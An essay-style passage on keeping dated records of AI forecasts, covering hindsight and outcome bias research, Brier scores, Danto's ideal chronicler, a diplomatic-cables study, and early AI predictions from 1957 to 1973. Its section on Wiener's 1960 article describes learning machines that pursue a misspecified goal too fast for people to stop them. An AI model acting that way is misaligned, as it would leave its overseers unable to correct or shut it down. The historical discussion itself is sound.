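# Recording AI progress as it happens, and using the record to judge who foresaw what

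## What hindsight distorts, and what people at the time cannot see

People have been writing down what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what they expect of it and what they fear from it since the 1950s. Some of this writing is chronicle, a dated account of events written as they happen, before anyone knows how they end. Some is forecast, a dated statement about a future event or quantity, best given with a probability or a range. Some is warning, a statement that harm may follow unless somebody does something, so people who act on it can prevent that harm. Later readers can use all this writing, along with test scores, expert surveys and companies' internal documents, to work out who foresaw what.

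Judging who foresaw what requires a record made at the time, because memory is poor evidence. After an AI system does something that few people expected, some commentators say that nobody could have known, and others say that they knew all along. Both claims are about what was in people's minds before the event, which nobody can go back and inspect. Psychologists have studied the second claim for fifty years and found that people can make it sincerely and still be wrong. Philosophers have done most of the work on the first claim, though in 2019 researchers tested a version of it on two million diplomatic cables.

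### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Research on it began with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral thesis. In *Hindsight bias*, his account of the research's origins, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which examined how critics came to blame the naval commander there for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack. Historians had long complained about this sort of second-guessing, and Fischhoff wanted an experiment that could distinguish it from honest learning.

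His results came out in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. The passages covered the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. Each had four possible outcomes. Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. The "Before" group read only the passage. Each of the four "After" groups also read a sentence that gave a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Only one outcome could be true, so three of the four After groups received a false report. All the students then gave the four outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%.

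The averages for the Gurkha war, with twenty English-speaking students in each group, were these:

| Outcome | Probability from students with no report | Probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

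The British won, so the last three rows give the effect of false reports. These raised the probability students gave to the reported outcome by 14.7 to 17.1 percentage points, while the true report raised it by 23.4. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. The probability rose in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Only 2.1% of the After students called the outcome certain. Fischhoff's name for the effect, "creeping determinism", fits this pattern, because the past had come to look somewhat more inevitable than it should.

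The reports also changed what the students counted as evidence. The students rated the relevance of every fact in the passage on a seven-point scale, including the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Among Hebrew-speaking students, that fact's average rating was 4.28 for those who read no report, 5.78 for those who read that the British had won, and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The same thing happens when commentators pick out the early signs of an event after it has happened.

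Fischhoff granted that an outcome is evidence and that people should learn from it. A judge who has seen four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, can properly raise an estimate of 50% on hearing of another Gurkha victory. But such learning could not justify the results of his next two experiments. In one, 80 students read passages with an outcome attached and had to answer as if they did not know it. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know it. The right answer in both tasks was whatever someone ignorant of the outcome would say, yet knowing the outcome still added 9.2 points on average in the first and 8.7 in the second. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8.

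Fischhoff's preferred explanation for why the instruction does so little is that people immediately fit an outcome into everything else they know about the event, and give more weight to the facts that agree with it. They can't later subtract the outcome, because their earlier view no longer exists in its original form. This process is ordinary and mostly useful. In the experiments in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023), people who learned some true values misremembered their old guesses but also made better guesses about new items. Roese and Vohs (2012) rightly say in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, that knowing the outcome helps anyone who is planning what to do next but misleads anyone who is judging what a person in the past could have known.

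Hindsight bias is smaller than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. They suspected that quizzes built from almanac facts can produce unusually large effects. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), who found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The atlas lists one more failure, but its description is so close to theirs that it may be the same study. So the bias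 is probably real, varies a good deal with the material, and shifts an estimate by some points without making an unlikely event seem certain. A shift of that size is enough to cause trouble when people dispute whether someone had thought an event more likely than not.

### What a written forecast adds

A different kind of study bears more directly on people who say they knew what would happen. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, including that Nixon would meet Mao at least once and that the two superpowers would agree on a joint space programme. The students were not told there would be a follow-up. Between two weeks and several months after each trip, the researchers asked the same students to recall their original estimates,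 or reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and then to mark which events they believed had happened.

Most students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. This was true of 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The opposite shift, for events they believed had not happened, was weak and could have been due to chance. The students' original forecasts had contained surprises, such as events they had rated very unlikely that then took place, but these surprises had almost disappeared from the forecasts they remembered. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect this only because they had kept the original questionnaires.

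A written forecast can correct only part of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs separate the bias into three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". A dated forecast shows whether the first is true. It also helps to test the third, since a person who gave an event a 15% chance would have to explain how they knew it would happen. It does very little about the second. Someone can read an accurate record of everybody's doubts and still conclude that the doubters were foolish, because the outcome now looks inevitable.

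In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff (1980) reported that warning people about hindsight bias had little effect in experiments. Making them argue that things might have turned out differently worked better, though he doubted that even this was adequate. He also described how Douglas Freeman, while writing the life of Robert E. Lee, resolved to know nothing about any period later than the one he was working on. Fischhoff admired the plan but pointed out that Freeman presumably already knew how the war had ended. He concluded that "a well-preserved record is the best remedy to hindsight bias" and recommended going back to the original documents, such as any transcripts of the information that reached the command at Pearl Harbor before seven that morning, or any notebook listing the shares an investor considered before choosing.

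This conclusion is sensible, but it rests more on logic than on trials. Fischhoff's 2025 retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, states firmly that warnings have no discernible effect, but says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

### Outcome bias and the Brier score

Even with a complete record that everyone reads correctly, people can still make a second error, outcome bias. This means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person who made it knew at the time.

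Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one story, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Success would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the 8% risk in both cases, so the death gave them no new information about the decision. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

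Outcomes are some evidence of how good a decision was, as Baron and Hershey were careful to acknowledge. When a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision. A run of similar decisions also provides evidence that a single decision cannot. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance may have been right about the chance even if the event happens, but if half of her 10% events happen, her estimates were too low.

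The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Luck affects a single score much more than an average over many questions, so one famous hit or miss is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Averages are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others.

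### The ideal chronicler

Better memory and fairer judges would not answer the other complaint, that nobody could have known. The philosopher Arthur Danto stated it in its strongest form in the 1960s. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened, learns of each new event as it happens, and writes it all down. He argued that even this record would fall short as history.

Danto's example is the Thirty Years War. In 1618 the chronicler could describe in every physical detail the angry Protestants in Prague and the officials they threw out of a window. But the chronicler could not write "the Thirty Years War begins", because there was no fact yet about how long the war would last. Likewise, on the day Isaac Newton was born, the chronicler would record his birth but have no grounds for giving him more room than the other babies. Danto used the term "narrative sentence"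 for a description of an event that refers to later events. Historians write such sentences all the time, for instance when they call something a turning point or a first step.

This problem differs from hindsight bias, in which people misjudge what the evidence had supported, as Fischhoff's students did. A historian who writes that a war of thirty years began in 1618 is correct. A reader makes the mistake later, by wondering how people in 1618 could have failed to see that the war would last thirty years.

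The argument's logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often the problem matters in practice. People called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic on the day they happened, and historians still do. Perhaps most important events are recognized as important right away.

### Two million cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure how well judgments of an event's importance at the time match later ones. In an ideal test, one team of experts would rate every event as it occurred, and another team would rate the same events many decades later. Nobody has such data, so the study used all 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979 that the government had released, and treated each cable as an event. Most were about routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy receptions. The later judgments came from *Foreign Relations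 of the United States*, an official series in which professional historians publish, decades later, the documents they consider important. The historians had chosen 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

To measure how each cable was judged at the time, the researchers built a score from 22 pieces of information attached to it. For example, the label "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the score, as did "eyes only" handling and a secret classification. Tags that marked a cable as administrative lowered it. Two historians who knew the period set the weights by hand after reading hundreds of cables.

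In the full collection, the cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to be among the historians' choices than the cables with the lowest. Two other results made the diplomats look better. Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores concerned the biggest events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. And when the researchers mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the cables with the highest scores were almost always chosen ones.

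The reason is that cables that did not matter far outnumbered those that did. Suppose, to use invented figures, that diplomats had marked as urgent half of the cables that historians would later choose and only 2% of the rest, which would be impressive judgement. They would then have marked about 860 of the chosen cables and about 39,000 of the others, so an urgent cable would have roughly a one in 46 chance of being historic. People who call events historic face the same problem, with far more events to choose from.

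Next the researchers built a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's chronicler. It could use everything in the files, including the tags and the text of the messages, which it sorted into 500 topics. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on those from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' importance score | Machine-learning chronicler |
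|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |

The model's improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses (1 is perfect), was 0.14, four times that of the importance score on the same cables. It still missed 141 of the 168. It was also trained on the historians' choices for the six earlier years, which no one in 1979 could have used because the historians made them decades later. A chronicler confined to the 1970s would presumably have done worse.

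One of the model's misses was a cable about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The model gave it the second-lowest score of any cable the historians chose. It was unclassified, filed as administrative, and the only cable of its kind in the volumes for those years. Scholars now read it as part of the history of gay rights, because the questions historians want to ask have changed.

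### How much the test proves

The study's weak point is that one official series on a single country's foreign policy, compiled by a small number of historians, has to serve as the verdict of history. The sociologist Emily Erikson raised this in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), though she also praised the attempt. The compilers cannot have read all two million cables, and when many cables dealt with one negotiation they would have printed only a few. Risi and colleagues checked the model's 173 false alarms by hand and found that 83 were about the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged. Counting those 83 as successes would raise its score substantially, from 0.14 to 0.24, but that is still poor. They also conceded that there may be many histories, with the same events ranked differently in each.

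The measure of what people considered important at the time is also weak. Diplomats mark a cable secret and urgent to get somebody senior to read it that night, not to predict what historians will value. The two people who decided which labels signalled importance did so forty years later, knowing how the 1970s turned out. The four-point gap therefore measures how well handling labels predict one editorial selection, not the rate at which people in general recognise history. These weaknesses are not evidence that importance is easy to spot.

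*What did Danto show?*, a recent paper, accepts that the chronicler cannot write the historian's sentences but denies that this sets history apart from science. When a population of animals splits in two, no biologist can tell at the time whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what the descendants do. The paper distinguishes this from similar-looking cases in which the facts already exist but observers lack the concept they need to recognize them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and failed to notice the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them, because they lacked the concept of a glacial valley. Astronomers likewise took photographs in which a black hole is now visible before they had the concept of one.

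The paper concludes that this has negligible practical importance, since everybody knows that some explanations have to wait. That seems too dismissive for someone deciding what to write down. More detail will not help anyone predict what an event will lead to if that is not yet settled. But if people merely lack the right concept, their successors will want the detail, which is why the old photographs were worth keeping. A chronicler cannot tell which situation applies, so it is safer to record more than seems important, including dull administrative items, and let later readers sort through it. Software can help them. *Scientific American* reports that a version of the cables model, tuned for this job, could discard 96% of the cables while keeping 80% of those the historians wanted.

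### The case for keeping records, and the fear of being graded

Most of the case for keeping records follows from what the experiments found. A dated record lets later judges compare an outcome with what people expected at the time, without relying on memories that may have changed even when people are being honest. It can also make a claim testable if the author has said what would count as being wrong.

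It is easy to neglect to set rules in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Forecasters now call this decision resolution, and without such rules people can find something to fit almost any prophecy. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study of the risks of nuclear reactors, and in 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island had its accident. Fischhoff remarked a year later, in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, that it was not clear what the accident implied about the study. The study had made a prediction of sorts, but nobody had agreed how to judge it against such an event. The same essay quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis on a performer of psychic feats who owed much of his success to never saying beforehand which result would be the surprising one. This helped him because some coincidence is much more likely to occur than any particular one.

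The record also has to keep the forecasts that failed. People notice the forecasts that came true and forget the rest, which is one way to create a selection effect, a false impression caused by which forecasts someone chose to look at.

The main objection to recording predictions and grading them later is that it changes what people write. Experts who know their predictions will be graded in five years may say only that something "is possible", give a probability of 50%, or decline to comment. The record then reflects their caution instead of what they believe.

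Part of the objection has a mathematical answer. Say a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and announces *q*. The Brier score that she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She cannot control the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one she believes, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 80% but says 50% to be safe, her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. This rule therefore discourages hedging by forecasters who care about their average score. It will not reassure someone who fears one embarrassing headline, and it cannot score predictions that give no number.

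Experiments on whether being graded makes people think better have had mixed results. People who know what their audience believes tend to drift towards that view. They often weigh the evidence more carefully, and pay more attention to the parts that do not fit, when they expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much of this work, told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always changes how people decide but does not always improve it. He said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" made people more self-critical. The effect depends on who answers to whom, for what, and under which ground rules.

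*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports more discouraging results. In its experiments, holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse, although certain kinds of accountability helped in some settings. Forecasts about AI have both features. A volume on intelligence analysis that the National Academies published in 2011 drew a similar lesson from the wider literature, after years of calls for more accountability over the attacks of September 2001 and the weapons never found in Iraq. It described accountability as "no panacea" and urged careful field trials before any agency relied on it.

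A good reason to keep records is that a written forecast is useful to whoever reads it later, whether or not writing it down made the forecaster any wiser. The Nixon questionnaires, for example, exposed a bias in students who did not know that anyone would check their answers. The claim that grading improves forecasters' judgment is a weak defence of keeping records.

Experts who stay silent are harder to deal with. Laboratory subjects have to answer, so we can learn little from these experiments about experts who would rather not, and a scoring rule doesn't penalize people who never submit a forecast. Putting the same questions to everyone and publishing the names of those who declined would reveal some of this silence. Private notes also help, because people don't write a diary to please an audience, but they can wait until they know the outcome before deciding whether to share it.

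## AI predictions of 1957 to 1973, as written and as remembered

The best-known forecasts about AI come from the field's first fifteen years, and people usually quote them to show that AI researchers always overpromise. Most of the forecasts did fail. But modern readers tend to see them as single sentences, without their conditions and sometimes with the wrong date, and a journalist may have invented at least one. Enough of the original texts survive to compare what the forecasters wrote with what later writers attributed to them.

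### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were among the founders of AI research. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a talk that the two had prepared together, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. A journal printed it the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Heuristics are rules of thumb that let a program skip most of the possibilities instead of working through them all, and the two men had helped to write a program that used them to prove theorems in logic. On the strength of this and a few other programs, Simon predicted that within ten years:

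1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most psychological theories would be written as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

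He also said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", for which he gave no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes him at length, including Simon's easily overlooked warning to his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

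Only the chess prediction has a clear outcome. No computer was champion when the deadline passed in November 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997. The other three predictions had no rules for deciding whether they had come true, so anyone could argue about what was "important" or "considerable". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus describes one such argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique of the field that he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had supposedly missed. Dreyfus looked it up and found it credited to Pappus, around AD 300.

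Computer music was also hard to judge. Simon said in 1957 that a competent judge had found the output of a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey of the field for *Fortune* magazine, Burck (1964) wrote that the same university's best-known computer composition was by common consent "no great shakes."

Burck also reported that Simon stood by his forecast three years before its deadline. Simon was still defending it in 1998, when the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him to ask for a reference. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He added that some people never seem to learn, so it is hard to tell how serious he was.

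Dreyfus sensibly suggested that AI researchers meet in November 1967, on the tenth anniversary, "to measure their vision against reality". Instead, people kept repeating the chess prediction and mostly forgot the others. AGIRecord, a present-day list of failed predictions, quotes only the chess prediction. A recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page changes the date of the talk to 1956 and the occasion to Simon's inaugural address as the society's president. Even the long extracts in Conversable Economist cut the fourth prediction off after "qualitative statements", which leaves a prediction that could hardly fail.

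### Simon, Minsky and Good on human-level machines

Simon also famously predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date this prediction to 1965. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, read many early predictions in their original context and dates this one to 1960 (Muehlhauser 2016). His date moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980, but the prediction failed on either date.

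The line comes from a passage about which jobs people would still be doing in twenty years. Simon expected them to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant machines with fully human abilities. That is possible, but people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines are able to do, if the machines are more useful elsewhere. The context shows that Simon was not predicting that nobody would work in 1980. It does much less to limit his claim about what machines would be able to do, which he introduced with the word "technologically".

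Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He defined neither phrase. If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, he was wrong by the late 1990s. His other statements from the decade were looser. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. In 1964 he told *Fortune* that a computer able to hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it". That last forecast could not be proved wrong without a measure of effort agreed in advance.

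The mathematician I. J. Good was more precise, and Muehlhauser found four of his estimates.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989), if it came within a century |
| 1962 | A machine able to design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond the cleverest person in every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
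| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1965 estimate is the one people remember, and it is the most cautious of the four. Taken literally, "more probable than not" could mean 51%. The century ended without such a machine, so a forecast of 51% would have a Brier score of 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50%. Good's more specific dates did worse. They were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them, so for at least eleven years he kept predicting the event about twenty years ahead.

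### The *Life* quotation

The most extreme prediction of the period appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in Brad Darrach's article on a Stanford robot called Shakey. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of starting to educate itself it would reach genius level. No such machine existed by 1978, the latest date the prediction allowed.

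Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence. Two histories of AI describe an angry rebuttal that Minsky wrote soon after the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as ready to explore the moon for months unaided, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

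All this makes Darrach an unreliable source, but it doesn't establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy saying anything like it is from 1977. Minsky may have misremembered his own forecast, as the students in the Nixon study did theirs. The rebuttal would be better evidence, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy.

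A quotation can also become inaccurate without anyone inventing anything. Burck wrote in 1964 that Minsky, "one of the most assiduous of the optimists", believed in a coming era that "will quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". Sixty years later, Kahn (2024) looked back at the article for *Fortune* in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, and wrote that "AI researchers" predicted "an era dominated by" such machines. Kahn attributes Minsky's belief to researchers in general and drops "quite possibly". He also leaves out Burck's observation that the researchers "disagree widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do and even about what they had done.

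### Dreyfus on chess, and the Lighthill report

Accounts of the critics have changed too. Dreyfus's opponents portrayed him as the man who said computers could not play chess and then lost to one. In 1965 he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", a claim about the programs of the day that a few games would have settled. His best evidence was a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In the same year the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that machines could "most certainly play a respectable amateur game". Arthur Samuel, who had taught an IBM computer to play checkers, told Burck in 1964 that no chess program was much better than an advanced novice.

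Dreyfus also made a forecast, placing chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". He argued that the possible lines of play multiply so fast that a program has to discard most of them unexamined. To discard the right ones, it must judge, for example, whether a piece is in danger, and that depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. A simple definition of danger would make the program play crudely, while a complete one would be circular. He thought people avoid this problem by making their idea of danger only as precise as the move requires. He admitted that he did not know how complete the definition would have to be for good or even mediocre chess. He also expected that a human player with a machine to count out the variations would be "a formidable opponent".

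His MIT colleague Seymour Papert replied with a long and very rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). It has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", with a subsection headed "Nor Can Dreyfus", and reports that a machine had "effortlessly defeated" Dreyfus while a paper of his was in press. That game was played after Dreyfus wrote the paper, so it is no evidence about the programs he was describing. Papert's serious objection was that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. For chess, that was the right question. Dreyfus was right about the chess programs of 1967 but wrong about chess in the long run, since Deep Blue won with vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1965.

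Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading Dreyfus's own work he thought the critique of 1960s methods was "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". That is fair, but Dreyfus also contended that machines able to guess riddles or translate language in context "could not be digital computers", and digital computers now do both. Muehlhauser notes in Dreyfus's defence that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the time. Dreyfus also quoted with approval a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for a machine whose individual components have no simple, describable function. Today's neural networks fit that description fairly well, though they run on ordinary digital hardware.

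The other famous critic, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, reviewed the field for a British research council in a report published in 1973. He concluded that discoveries in no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", the same multiplying of possibilities that Dreyfus had pointed to in chess. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the report led the government to end support for AI research in all but two British universities.

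According to some histories, the first "AI winter" began around then. This is one of Danto's narrative sentences, which nobody could have written in 1973. Senior researchers introduced the phrase at a panel in 1984 to warn of what might follow that decade's excitement. Histories also differ on whether the 1970s were a bad time for AI. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", and a student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 remembered explosive growth.

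### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener's remark about chess comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May. People now read the article for its undated warning about machines that learn. Wiener argued that these machines can arrive at strategies their designers did not foresee, and that they work faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A mistake in the goal can therefore do its damage before anyone corrects it.

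One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it. Another was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener wrote that anyone using such a machine had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

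Samuel answered in the same journal in September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, it puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified.

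Wiener and Samuel did disagree about originality. Wiener thought that checkers programs which beat their own programmers had shown some, while Samuel, who had written such a program, thought that his won through memory, accuracy and speed. But Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's bottle factory example, in which the machine has no will and causes harm by doing exactly what its programmer specified. Subsidiary intentions derived from a badly chosen goal would be dangerous for the same reason.

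Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he never changed his mind. Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981) wrote in a comment on one of Wiener's older papers that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel had a stronger case against Wiener's forecasts from the early 1950s, when Wiener expected the automatic factory too soon and thought computers would not be able to take over the handling of information, which became their main use.

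Wiener's warning had no deadline and was about machines more capable than any yet built, so the absence of a disaster by 1981 could not show whether he was right. Interest in his argument has since revived. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes how closely some of the paper's passages match present discussions of AI risk. Readers who discover Wiener through such posts see the passages that have lasted, but seldom his forecasts about factories.

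### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser looked up these predictions because he had often heard that AI's history of hype is a reason to discount today's forecasts, and he wanted to know whether that history was true. He concluded that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973 and that later writers exaggerate some of its best-known examples. He found that after about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

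He also found people who were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider passed on an estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military importance before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership once the means had been developed, and wrote that this period might last 10 years or 500. At a panel in 1961 Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines getting smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

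In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser knew of no earlier survey. Michie asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, and 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. About three-quarters therefore expected it to take longer than Simon or Minsky had suggested in their boldest predictions. Unfortunately, nobody ran such a survey in 1962, and by 1972 some of the disappointments had already arrived.

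Muehlhauser's evidence is good on individuals and thin on the field as a whole. He read or skimmed several histories and checked many quotations against their sources, but he calls the work incomplete and unsystematic. Most early AI papers had no forecast in them at all, and he points out that sceptics may have had less reason to write one. He also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts and found that only five came from the earliest AI scientists. (His four categories add up to 75. The last of them, "other", should probably be 19 and not 29, which would also fit his statement that the first three make up about 70% of the total.)

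He tried to work out whether he would have believed the optimists himself. He guesses that he might have after less than 15 hours of study, but that after more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He puts little weight on this guess because he cannot read Dreyfus without knowing what happened in the next fifty years.

The dated originals support the claim that some of the most prominent people in the field were wrong by decades. The claim that AI researchers in general expected human-level machines within twenty years rests on Simon, Minsky, Good and a few recollections, and Michie's survey counts against it, at least for 1972. The claim that researchers have "always" expected this has even less support, because the field became more cautious after 1973.

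Collections of failed predictions make the early researchers look more uniform than they were. The collecting began early. Dreyfus got one prediction, that a machine would read a whole page at a glance by 1959, from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who, Dreyfus wrote, "also likes to collect unfulfilled prophesies". Shannon's remark that machine superiority was a long way off makes a poor anecdote, though it is as old as most of the famous predictions and was much more accurate.

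### Whether AI is always twenty years away

A larger collection of predictions should be a better guide than a handful of quotations. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used one that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had built from a literature search for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Of its 257 predictions, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the author gave a 50% chance. If someone predicted only superintelligence or only partial AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

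Assigning dates to the predictions took a good deal of judgement. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong mentions having to decide whether "during this century" meant a range or an end date. For Good's 1965 prediction, the first reading gives 1982 and the second gives 2000.

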